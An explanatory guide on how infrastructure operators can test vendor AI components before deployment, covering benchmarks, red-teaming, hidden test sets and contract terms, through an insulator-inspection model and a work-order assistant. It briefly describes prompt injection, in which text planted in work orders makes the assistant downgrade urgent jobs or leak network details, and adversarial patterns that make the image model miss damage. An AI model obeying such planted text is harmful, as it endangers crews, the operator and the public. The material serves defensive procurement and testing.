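# Testing AI components from vendors before deployment: benchmarks, red-team evidence and acceptance tests

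## What a buyer needs to establish before an AI component goes live

Operators of power networks, railways, waterworks and hospitals now run a good deal of software that is trained on examples rather than programmed with explicit rules. Most buy it as an AI component, which is a trained model, or a product built around one, that the buyer installs in a larger system. Before the component goes live, the buyer has to find out whether it does the job well enough on the buyer's own inputs, and how badly it can fail when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Buyers usually do this with an acceptance test, which a delivered product must pass before the buyer approves it for use. The acceptance threshold is the result, fixed in advance, that separates a pass from a fail.

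The running example is an electricity network operator buying two AI components. The first is an image model that checks 200,000 inspection photographs a year and flags those showing a damaged insulator, the glass or ceramic part that holds a live conductor away from the steel tower. About 1%, or 2,000, show damage. The second is an assistant built on a language model. It reads work orders and drafts maintenance requests, which a planner then checks.

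### Who knows what about the component

The model developer trains the model, the vendor turns it into a product and sells it, the integrator connects the product to the buyer's systems, and the buyer runs it and is accountable for it. One company may fill several of these roles. In joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, advise infrastructure operators to agree explicitly with the other parties on who is responsible for what over the system's life.

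Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but don't know how customers will use them. Customers best understand that use and the risks if the model fails, but they may never hear about limitations found earlier in the supply chain. So although the buyer knows the least about the model, it knows the most about the job and can build a test from that knowledge.

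Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the user. A supplier may withhold what it knows for commercial reasons. It may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' parts interact, and stay invisible until the component is in use. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes vendors claiming trade secrecy over algorithms and training data when dealing with buyers who often lack the capacity to evaluate a system anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, officials at all five US agencies covered complained of limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.

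A vendor that builds on another company's model may be unable to answer a buyer's harder questions, because it has limited access to the model and can't probe it as it would its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines this difficulty for developers who must explain their predictions.

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages, while the parts together can behave in ways that none of them shows alone. If the assistant's vendor shortens long work orders to save money before passing them to the model, and the operator's crews write their safety notes at the bottom, the model and the shortening step can both work as intended while the drafts leave out the hazards. Only a test of the assembled product, in the configuration that will go live, would catch this.

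### How engineers accept ordinary equipment

The *acceptance test* entry (2001) in Electropedia, the electrical industry's online dictionary, defines the term as a contractual test to prove to the customer that an item meets certain conditions in its specification. An acceptance test therefore requires a specification.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) sets out requirements and checklists for acceptance testing of control systems in chemical works, water treatment and similar plants. The process starts from a functional requirements specification, which lists what the system must do but leaves open how. The factory acceptance test usually takes place at the vendor's premises. Testers start the system up and shut it down, set off the alarms, and make a redundant unit fail to check whether its partner takes over. They record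 every problem on a punch list, with the corrective action, the party responsible and the completion date. After delivery, a site acceptance test checks the installation against the specification and the applicable standards, and a site integration test checks that the subsystems work together. The checklists for each test end with a certificate.

Security requirements can be handled the same way. For each requirement, such as removing unnecessary services and programs, Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber Security Procurement Language for Control Systems* (2008) provides contract wording, factory-test and site-test measures, and maintenance guidance. The document is old, but its practice of pairing each requirement with a test that checks it is well worth keeping for AI.

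All of this depends on unstated properties of the equipment. If a relay must open above a certain current, a tester can apply that current and check that it opens. A relay that opens one day will open the next unless something has broken. When the vendor fixes an item on the punch list, it usually stays fixed.

### Where the routine breaks down for a trained model

Nobody can write down exactly what a damaged insulator looks like. The specification can require the model to flag damage, but people will disagree about whether that includes a chip the size of a fingernail, a burn mark, or bird droppings that look like a burn mark. If engineers could state the full rule, they could program it and wouldn't need a model. The assistant's output is even harder to specify, because one work order allows many acceptable drafts and no list of them exists.

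CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. One requirement limits data aggregation to 80% of network bandwidth, which any tester could measure. Another is that erroneous alarms be "rare", and the buyer has to turn that word into a number. The buyer also has to collect examples with agreed answers to test the model against, because nobody can write a rule that gives the right prediction in every case.

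Even when the correct answers are agreed, a test produces a rate whose usefulness depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the image model catches 95% of the photographs with damage and wrongly flags 2% of those without (both figures are invented for the example). Over a year it catches 1,900 of the 2,000 damaged cases but also flags 3,960 of the 198,000 sound ones, so only about one flag in three is right. In a sales demonstration where half the photographs show damage, nearly 98% of the same model's flags would be right. The difference comes from the base rate, which is how common the thing to be detected is among all inputs. Because only 1% of the operator's photographs show damage, a program that never flags anything would be 99% accurate on them.

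Operating conditions are the mix of inputs, equipment and users a component will have in service. They include the base rate, cameras, weather and insulator types. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in service. In a case closely parallel to the insulator model, GAO reports that the US disaster agency FEMA used a model to assess building damage from aerial images, and its officials expected accuracy problems with images from regions not in the training data.

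A punch list of defects to fix before acceptance also works less well for an AI component. A vendor can replace one faulty relay, but to correct an error on one photograph it has to retrain or adjust the model, which may then get wrong some photographs it used to get right.

Makers of language models usually build in randomness, so the same work order can produce a good draft in the morning and a bad one in the afternoon. If the assistant gets a particular order wrong one time in twenty, a single trial will pass 95% of the time, and five trials in a row will all pass about 77% of the time. One clean run is therefore weak evidence, and a buyer needs statistics to work out how many cases and repeats to run. The image model is easier to test in this respect, because models of its kind normally give the same answer to the same file.

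Finally, unlike ordinary faults, attacks are aimed at a component's weak spots. An attacker can try thousands of variations of a photograph or a sentence, keep the one that works and use it every time. A component that errs on one input in 10,000 in normal service might err on every input an attacker picks, so its normal error rate doesn't indicate how it will perform under attack. Attackers targeted control systems long before AI, but a tester can check for some of those weaknesses directly, for example by confirming that an unnecessary service is gone or that a firewall blocks a port. In a trained model, the weakness can lie in the learned behaviour itself, and switching off a service won't remove it.

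### What mistakes would cost the operator

If the image model misses a cracked insulator, the insulator stays on the line until the next inspection or until it fails. Failure can cause an outage, a fallen conductor and, in dry country, a fire. The harm also depends on what staff do with the photographs the model doesn't flag. If engineers used to look at all 200,000 and now look only at the flagged ones, nobody will see the damage in the rest. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about relying on AI in this way.

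A false alarm does less harm than a miss. An engineer looks at the photograph and dismisses it, or at worst sends a crew up a healthy tower. The operator would accept a fair number of false alarms to avoid one miss, but there is a limit. The invented 2% rate produces roughly 16 false flags every working day, and people who dismiss that many may get careless and dismiss a real fault.

A successful attack on the image model would most likely make it miss damage that the attacker has chosen. Someone who can alter the image files on their way from the inspection contractor, or attach a pattern to the tower itself, might get damaged insulators passed as sound. These misses could all fall on the line that feeds a hospital, whereas random misses would be spread across the whole network. The attacker might instead prefer to trigger so many false flags that the engineers stop reading them.

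A miss is a fault or safety note in the work order that the assistant leaves out of the maintenance request. The repair doesn't happen, or the crew arrives without knowing that a neighbouring circuit is live. A false alarm is a request for work that nobody needs, perhaps because the model has invented a fault, and it wastes a planner's time or a crew's trip. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the material a language model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker could do this because contractors write many work orders and staff paste emails into them. The planted text could make the assistant lower the priority of an urgent job or copy details of the network into a document that outsiders receive.

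Both components sit in the business systems, one step away from operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, so neither operates a switch. That limits the damage as long as the planner reads the drafts properly. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, and a planner who approves every draft unread has more or less handed those decisions to the model.

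### Benchmarks, adversarial inputs and red teams

A buyer can draw on three kinds of evidence about these errors, and each answers its own question.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to measure or compare models. For the operator, it might be 5,000 photographs, each with the correct answer attached. It measures how often the component is right on inputs like these, so the score may not hold if the photographs it handles in use are different.

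An adversarial input is an input designed to make a model fail, such as a photograph with a carefully computed speckle or a work order with a hidden instruction. Testers can run a collection of such inputs through the component to show the buyer whether the component withstands known tricks.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers or careless users and look for ways to make the component fail. They make up their inputs as they go and follow whatever looks promising. The buyer learns from their findings what someone with a given level of skill, access and time can make the component do.

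Good results of one kind can't make up for missing results of another. The image model might score very well on clear photographs but fail on every tower that carries a certain sticker. A red team might find a dozen ways to fool the assistant without showing the operator how often it garbles an ordinary work order. The operator can't order a ready-made test either. Officials at NIST, the US standards institute, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

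### From solicitation to live use

Formal tests conventionally come after the buyer has chosen a vendor. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, an article about the engineering association's standard for buying AI, gives a different order: problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. The buyer therefore evaluates the solution before negotiating the contract. US government guidance also encourages federal agencies to test AI both before and after they award a contract. A careful buyer would do the same, and for the network operator the sequence would run roughly as follows.

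1. The operator defines the problem, asks whether some established, simpler method would do, and works out what each kind of error costs. The thresholds come from those costs.
2. It issues the solicitation, the invitation to bid, which states the requirements, the evidence that vendors must supply and the operator's intention to run tests of its own.
3. It reads the vendors' evidence and tries the shortlisted components on its own cases.
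4. It negotiates the contract, which has to contain the thresholds and the right to test. Templates exist for parts of this. EEI's *Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk*, from the trade association of US electric companies, already covers the data that a company provides to train, test or use AI, and leaves the ownership with the company.
5. The vendor and the integrator deliver, and acceptance testing begins on separate test infrastructure. It moves on to more realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then to the production system. There the component can run on live inputs while the operator records its outputs and nobody acts on them, an arrangement known as shadow running.
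6. A named person with the authority to refuse compares the results with the thresholds and signs, or doesn't.
7. The component goes live. The operator monitors it and repeats tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the operator changes the way it uses it.

A buyer can miss the first step without noticing. The US General Services Administration bought software for tracking the maintenance of facilities and equipment, and the vendor included a chatbot it had offered as an extra, although the agency had not defined a requirement for one. *Fairness Theatre* lists other ways a buyer can acquire AI without much scrutiny, including subscriptions, donations and purchases too small to trigger a review. The network operator could easily acquire its assistant in an update to its existing work-order software. It would then have to write the specification itself before it could test anything.

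## What contracts and public rules let the buyer demand

A specification is of little use if the vendor won't let the operator test against it. Vendors often run the model on their own servers, replace it when they choose, and license it on terms that limit how customers may test it. An operator that asks to test the model only after signing has little to bargain with except the contract's renewal.

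US federal agencies buy AI under fairly detailed rules, and a private buyer can borrow the wording. Two of the texts are memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers AI purchases generally. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) covers large language models and carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in them.

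The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts that other agencies buy through, also has an AI contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. The law firm Wiley gives its effective date as 19 October 2026 in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations so that it can apply before formal rulemaking is complete. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause before October and may add it to existing contracts. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the rulemaking as a future step.

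### Access and time to test

A vendor that refuses access can still offer a demonstration using photographs it has picked. It may also offer a trial account that runs a newer or larger model than the one it will deliver, so good results in the trial would not show how well the delivered model performs.

Under M-25-22, agencies evaluating proposals must test what the bidders offer "to the greatest extent practicable". They should also consider building a test environment on their own networks. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly after the award, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time for an independent evaluation.

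OMB allows an exception under which an agency may let the vendor run the tests "when most appropriate", as long as the agency monitors them closely. Agencies short of engineers will be tempted to use this exception, but they are also the least able to monitor the tests.

The GSA clause is more specific about testing. Zava reports that it lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces. Testing the model alone would not reveal the safety notes lost when the assistant's vendor shortens work orders. Zava would try this kind of testing during the pilot, before anyone depends on it.

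Time is a bigger problem for the assistant than for the image model, because people have to judge the drafts. If a planner needs ten minutes per draft, judging 400 takes about 67 hours, or nine working days. Two weeks of access would barely cover one round, with no time to repeat it after a fix.

### Test data the vendor cannot see

A hidden test set consists of test cases that the buyer holds and the vendor has never seen. If the vendor gets the buyer's test photographs, it can train the model on them, and the score then partly measures memory. An engineer at the vendor might cause this without meaning to cheat, by adding the photographs to the training data along with everything else the buyer sent. Contamination is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in a model's training data.

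M-25-22 requires agencies to use data they have defined themselves in an independent evaluation. The data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to what the system handles in use.

That is awkward when the product runs on the vendor's servers, because the operator has to send the test photographs there. A test environment on the buyer's own network solves the problem if the vendor will install the model in it. Otherwise the contract has to restrict what the vendor can do with the photographs. OMB wants federal contracts to permanently prohibit the use of non-public agency data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The operator could copy that term and also require the vendor to delete the test inputs when the test ends. It should also keep the correct answers to itself, because the vendor can learn less from the photographs without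 them, though it can still learn something.

### Results that someone else can reproduce

Suppose the vendor reports that its image model caught 96% of damaged insulators. The operator can't check the figure without knowing how many photographs showed damage, where the photographs came from, which version of the model the vendor tested, and what confidence threshold it used for flagging damage. For the assistant, the operator also needs to know how many drafts the vendor generated per work order, in case the vendor scored only the best one.

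Where a vendor does the testing, M-25-22 directs agencies to require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". Contracts must also set out the vendor's testing and validation procedures, and they must not stop an agency from sharing the methods or results internally. Without the sharing term, the operator's purchasing department could have a report of serious failures that the planners who use the assistant aren't allowed to read.

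A final score explains little about software that takes several steps on its own. The GSA clause requires a summary of the system's recorded intermediate actions, the models it called, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. For the assistant, this summary might show that the model received only the top half of a work order. But the clause covers only what the system already does and records. Zava suggests getting one summary during the pilot and checking what is missing.

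Paperwork gets lighter treatment. Under M-26-04, every federal solicitation for a language model must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to send feedback.

A model card is the developer's summary of how it trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored. OMB notes that cards often include benchmark scores but doesn't require them. Agencies that decide they need more can also request separate benchmark scores, bias test results and information on red-teaming. OMB tells agencies to avoid, "where practicable", compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

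The memorandum asks for all this only to check for truthfulness and political neutrality. A footnote lets agencies use the same documents more broadly when they compare bids, provided the solicitation includes the relevant evaluation factors. A buyer who wants to judge accuracy on insulators should therefore list it as an evaluation factor in the solicitation.

### Notice of changes

If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the operator keeps relying on a test of a model that is no longer in use. The GSA clause gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness or weakens the system's guardrails. Zava adds that the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects the contractor found.

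The contractor has seven days to give notice after it identifies the change, so the buyer gets no advance warning. The image model handles about 3,850 photographs a week, of which about 38 show damage. If the same term applied to this model and an update cut its catch rate from 95% to 80%, it would miss about eight damaged insulators instead of two in the week between the vendor's discovery and its notice. It would also have been missing them at that rate since the update, and nobody can say in advance how long the vendor would take to identify the problem.

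The clause gives more protection for planned replacements. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor while the old model is still running, for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. When a third party controls the model, the contractor only has to tell the government within five business days of learning about the replacement and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it becomes available.

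That exception would probably cover the operator's assistant, whose vendor builds on another company's model. Zava cites a current case in which the developer Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November. Customers would have had about eight weeks to test the replacement if their vendor passed the notice on promptly, and about four if it waited a month. Zava therefore advises buyers to ask for the developer's original notice as well as the vendor's migration plan.

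In M-25-22, OMB only asks agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features to a product already under contract. The network operator should want a contract that requires this notice, and should also keep a way to detect unannounced changes.

### Rollback, suspension and termination

If a new version of the image model starts missing cracked insulators, the operator will want the old version back the same day. Without a rollback term, the vendor may answer that all its customers are on the new version and a fix is coming. OMB encourages but does not oblige agencies to require that vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or restore the previous one if the new one falls short. Rollback is also possible only while the old model exists, so the assistant's vendor can't restore a model that the developer has switched off.

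Suspension means that the buyer stops using the component while the contract continues. The GSA clause lets the government do this "at any time". Will notes that under the June 2026 draft the government could suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", and a contractor could have argued that it had addressed them. A private operator can usually stop using a product but may have to keep paying for it, so its contract should stop the fees as well. It also needs enough engineers to look through the photographs by hand in the meantime, or it won't dare to suspend the component.

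Termination requires a breach that both sides can recognise. M-26-04 advises agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a failure. The operator can label its acceptance threshold as material in the same way. Otherwise, a vendor that promised a model would catch 95% of damage and delivered one that catches 85% may say that the product works and has room for improvement.

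Ending a contract also costs money. After a termination for cause, GSA caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, and the buyer pays the rest. On a $400,000 order, the cap is $100,000. At closeout, the contractor must delete government data, including fine-tuned weights, copies and caches, and document the deletion. For the operator, that record should list every copy of the hidden test set.

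### Who falls outside the federal rules

M-25-22 doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies, to components of national security systems, to most AI bought for research, or to AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. It also doesn't govern how agencies regulate AI outside government, investigate AI providers, or work on general testing standards. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and renewals after that date.

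The most relevant exemption here is for common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Agencies must consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. Work-order software with an AI assistant added in an update might well qualify, and a federal agency could then buy it without any of the testing terms.

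GSA's clause covers document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it, according to Wiley. The clause could therefore cover the assistant that M-25-22 leaves out, but not the image model, because it applies only to language models. M-26-04 also concentrates on language models, though agencies must consider whether to extend it to others. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

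A few federal bodies, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, own power networks, but most American networks are private or belong to states, cities and cooperatives. All three texts are only templates for these non-federal owners.

### What Europe and the infrastructure guidance add

The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on the vendor, whoever the customer is. The provider of a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, but customers have no general right to read it.

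High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The image model might count as one if the operator relies on it to find dangerous faults, but the assistant probably wouldn't. The operator should get the vendor's classification in writing, since the duties depend on it.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A buyer should check which date is in force before relying on the Act, and can avoid depending on that date by writing the same duties into the contract.

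The EU model contractual clauses for AI turn the AI Act's requirements into promises that the supplier makes to a public buyer. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others, and their use is voluntary. They don't cover acceptance, payment, intellectual property or liability, so a buyer planning an acceptance test has to write the acceptance terms itself.

In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure operators to demand that vendors disclose how they have built AI into their products, to settle what vendors may do with operational data, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off. A vendor can ignore this advice until a customer puts it in a contract. Likewise, the procurement standard IEEE 3119-2025 gives a buyer a process to follow, but no rights against a vendor that hasn't agreed to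 it.

### Which texts require adversarial testing

Most of these texts would let a buyer attack the product as part of the test, but hardly any of them require it.

| Text | Whom it binds | Evidence | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Agency tests on agency-defined data | No specific duty |
| M-26-04 | Federal agencies buying language models | Policies and model cards; benchmark scores optional | Information on the vendor's red-teaming for bias, optional |
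| GSA clause | Contractors supplying language models | Automated government assessments, including of safety | Possible, at the government's choice |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Declared accuracy, documentation, resilience to attack | No set method |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers | Model evaluations | Required and documented |

For high-risk systems, the AI Act lists adversarial inputs among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. It doesn't specify how, though a provider would struggle to show that its system was protected without testing it on some of these inputs. The explicit duty to run adversarial tests falls on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. One of these developers might well supply the model inside the operator's assistant, but its tests would concern the model in general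 and wouldn't cover a hidden instruction in a work order that passes through the vendor's own software.

The operator therefore has to ask for adversarial testing in its own contract. The term should name the product and configuration to be tested, the kinds of attack, who carries them out, and what result counts as a failure. A general clause such as "The vendor shall ensure appropriate security" is not enough, because it specifies none of these.

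### Licence terms that forbid testing

Software licences have restricted testing for decades. In the early 1980s the database researcher David DeWitt published benchmark results in which Oracle's product did badly, and Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmarks without its permission. Other vendors copied the restriction, and lawyers still call this a DeWitt clause. Customers can usually still run tests, but a strict clause would prevent a network operator from warning a neighbouring operator that the image model fails on a certain type of tower.

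Licences often forbid customers to reverse-engineer software, probe it for weaknesses or bypass its safety measures. These terms hinder red-team testing, which involves the same activities. A vendor that detects a test may close the customer's account partway through. The terms have a legitimate purpose, since the vendor can't easily tell a customer's tester from a criminal.

A negotiated contract can override the vendor's standard terms if it includes an order of precedence, a term that states which document prevails in a conflict. The GSA clause includes one, so where the clause applies, it prevails over conflicting terms of service and click-wrap agreements, which users accept by clicking a button. Wiley lists this among the notable clarifications in the final text. A private contract should go further and give written permission for the attack tests, specifying the dates, the testers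 by name and the systems they may touch. It should also let the operator share results with its regulator, its outside testers and other operators at risk from the same fault, even if the vendor keeps its ban on general publication.

All this binds only the companies that sign. The assistant's vendor can waive its own terms, but not those of the model developer or the cloud company that hosts the model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US veterans' department. Under the first draft of GSA's clause, that company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every provision, even though it had a click-through agreement with the provider that it couldn't negotiate. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* found that the June draft did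 not fully resolve this problem. Before testing begins, the operator should ask its vendor to get written consent from each company whose systems the red team will reach.

### What vendors object to

Vendors reasonably worry about trade secrets, because a competitor could copy a model from its weights. GSA's June draft addressed some of these concerns with trade-secret protections and disclosure safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The operator can run an acceptance test of the image model without seeing the weights, by submitting photographs and checking which ones the model flags. Some attack methods work better with access to the weights, and an operator that wants those tests could hire an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement with the vendor.

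One objection to secret tests is that they let a buyer fail any vendor. GSA reserves the right to assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government determines. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the ideological part meant and that contractors should be able to understand the requirements (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology feared that an official could use the clause's wording on accuracy and objectivity to coerce a vendor, though he thought the final version was much better than the first.

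The operator can solve this by hiding the test cases and publishing everything else. It can tell bidders that the model must catch 95% of damage, define damage with example photographs, explain the scoring and name someone to settle disputes. If a vendor's model fails, the operator can show the vendor a sample of the photographs it got wrong, then remove them from the test set. This uses up some test cases, but a vendor that can't inspect any of its model's failures has good grounds to contest them.

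The objection about cost is harder to answer. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA to phase the clause in and to reduce compliance burdens that it feared would be disproportionate. GSA eased the clause, so the duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. But the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology vendors' group, told Will that several parts could still make it harder for companies to sell to the government.

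The buyer also loses something with each of these concessions. A small vendor can promise its best efforts to get early access to a new model, but if the developer refuses, the buyer gets no access and can't claim a breach of contract. Buyers could instead lower the vendor's costs by paying for the test themselves or by accepting one shared test report for the parts that don't vary between customers. The image model would still need testing on each operator's own photographs.

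### What a private buyer can negotiate

A private operator lacks GSA's buying power, and beyond what the law requires of vendors, it gets only what it can negotiate. Its bargaining position is strongest before it chooses a vendor, while two or three bidders still want the contract. If the invitation to bid includes the testing terms, the operator can also compare bidders on whether they accept them.

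It probably won't get everything, so it has to decide what to give up. It could live without the model's weights and without the right to publish benchmark scores. It shouldn't give up the right to test the assembled product on its own hidden cases, to hear of changes before they happen, or to refuse a version that fails. For the image model, the core of such a contract might read as follows (the figures are illustrative):

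- The vendor gives the operator 30 days' access to the product in the configuration it will use in service, before acceptance and again before any new version goes live.
- The vendor doesn't keep the operator's test inputs or train on them.
- Acceptance requires that the product catch at least 95% of damaged insulators in the operator's test set and wrongly flag no more than 2% of sound ones.
- The previous version stays available for 90 days after any change, and the operator may return to it at will.
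- If a version fails and the vendor doesn't correct it within 60 days, the operator may terminate and recover its fees from the date of the failure.

Even with good terms, Zava would still need to ask when the evaluation period starts and which address its team can call to reach the new model while the old one is still running. Vendors can also retire evaluation tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day as the Claude retirement. An operator that had built its tests on that service would have had to rebuild them just when it needed them to check a replacement model.

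A vendor selling a standard product to thousands of customers may refuse to negotiate. The operator can then switch the assistant off or, if the licence allows it, run it for a few months on work orders that planners also handle as usual and compare the results. It should avoid paying for several years in advance, because the threat to leave may be its only bargaining power.

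## How to read the vendor's own evidence

While the operator is drawing up its shortlist, nearly everything it knows about the components comes from vendors' brochures, questionnaires and tables of benchmark scores. This material can show that a product is worth testing, but rarely how well it works, and even an accurate figure can mislead.

### What a benchmark claim must state

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, quote a vendor that told American local governments its product had "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the assistant's vendor wrote the same, the operator couldn't check it, because no test result would clearly contradict it. A claim that the operator could check might look like this (the details are invented):

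| The claim must state | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Release 4.2 of the assistant with the settings customers get, one draft per work order |
| Test data and its origin | Work orders picked at random from those that two electricity companies issued in June 2026, after the model's training data ends |
| Metric | A draft is correct if it contains every fault, location and safety note in the order and invents none |
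| Number of cases | 450 correct drafts out of 500 |
| Uncertainty | 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 92% |
| Who ran it | The vendor's staff ran the assistant, and two planners from the electricity companies judged the drafts |

The confidence interval accounts for chance in which 500 orders were sampled. With 45 correct out of 50 orders, the score would still be 90%, but the interval would run from 79% to 96%. Neither interval accounts for the fact that the operator's work orders may be messier than the ones in the test.

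Test settings matter because many developers let customers choose how much a language model reasons before it answers. If a vendor tests at the highest setting but sells the product at a lower, cheaper one, it hasn't tested the product as sold.

The operator should also ask to see the 50 failures. A 90% score could mean 50 drafts with a wrong fault code, which would be a nuisance, or 50 without the safety note, which would rule the assistant out. For the image model, the operator needs both the share of damaged insulators caught and the share of sound ones wrongly flagged, because damage is too rare for overall accuracy to mean much.

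A vendor may reasonably run the test itself, but it matters who judged the drafts. The vendor's staff know which result they want, and they can score borderline drafts to favor it.

### What vendors write when buyers ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 mostly American public bodies, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed.

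Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Vendors that gave scores typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none had used a public dataset. No form earned the top score for performance. One of the better answers came from the vendor of an office chatbot, which disclosed that its 79.5% precision missed a target of 90% but didn't explain the method.

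Some vendors answered the performance question with business results, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time spent writing reports. Those results may interest a buyer, but they don't show whether the reports are accurate.

Vendors gave just as little detail about training data. One said only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". The network operator would want to know which countries the images came from, which insulator types they showed, and how many showed damage. Vendors were much better at describing what their products were for, and 16 forms got the top score on that.

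The vendors had several reasons for saying so little. Whatever they write to a government may become public under freedom-of-information law and reach competitors, and some regard their methods as their main advantage. Many build on another company's model and can't see its training data themselves. Others treated the form as advertising, which some buyers encouraged. A finance specialist at a small city, for example, said they cared only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming.

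A privately owned network operator can deal with the first of these reasons by signing a confidentiality agreement, since its correspondence isn't normally open to public-records requests. The agreement won't help if the vendor doesn't have the information.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works as the start of a conversation but shouldn't be the basis of a technical evaluation. For example, one vendor wrote that the conditions in which its product does badly "totally depend on the use case". A buyer can reply by describing its use case and asking again. If the network operator does this and the vendor still doesn't give a catch rate for damaged insulators, the vendor either hasn't measured it or doesn't like the result.

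The people interviewed had already chosen to take part in the coalition's work, so they were probably keener on disclosure than most. Other vendors may well disclose less. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, although counting the forms without results required little judgement.

One proposed remedy is for states to require a fact sheet before they award or renew a contract, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends. Its analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and only 5.3% addressed transparency. Requiring a fact sheet would get the blank fields filled in, but a vendor could comply by writing "high accuracy". A buyer that requires one should therefore replace the open question about performance with separate fields for the version,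 the test data, the metric and the other items in the table above.

### What earlier customers know

Other customers may know more about a product's weaknesses than a buyer can learn from its documents. In a GAO review of 13 federal AI acquisitions and 44 related contracts and agreements, officials at all five agencies said they had trouble working out how to test AI before and after the award.

To meet its deadlines, FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for natural disasters. This limited the AI terms it could include, and officials said they couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award. Maven, a military programme that looks for potential targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements, and officials found they couldn't hold vendors to account. They later gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing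 to larger contracts. GSA tests leading language models over time with its own set of tests, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

These buyers didn't write down much of what they learned. FEMA officials noticed that their building-damage model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record of doing so. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting signs of suicide risk in survey responses because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The department didn't document the lessons either. GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined in depth collected such lessons systematically. The agencies agreed to change their policies.

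GAO's sample is too small to show how common these problems are across the government. Still, the network operator should call two or three companies that already use the image model, including at least one the vendor didn't suggest, and ask what the model gets wrong.

### When the model has already met the test

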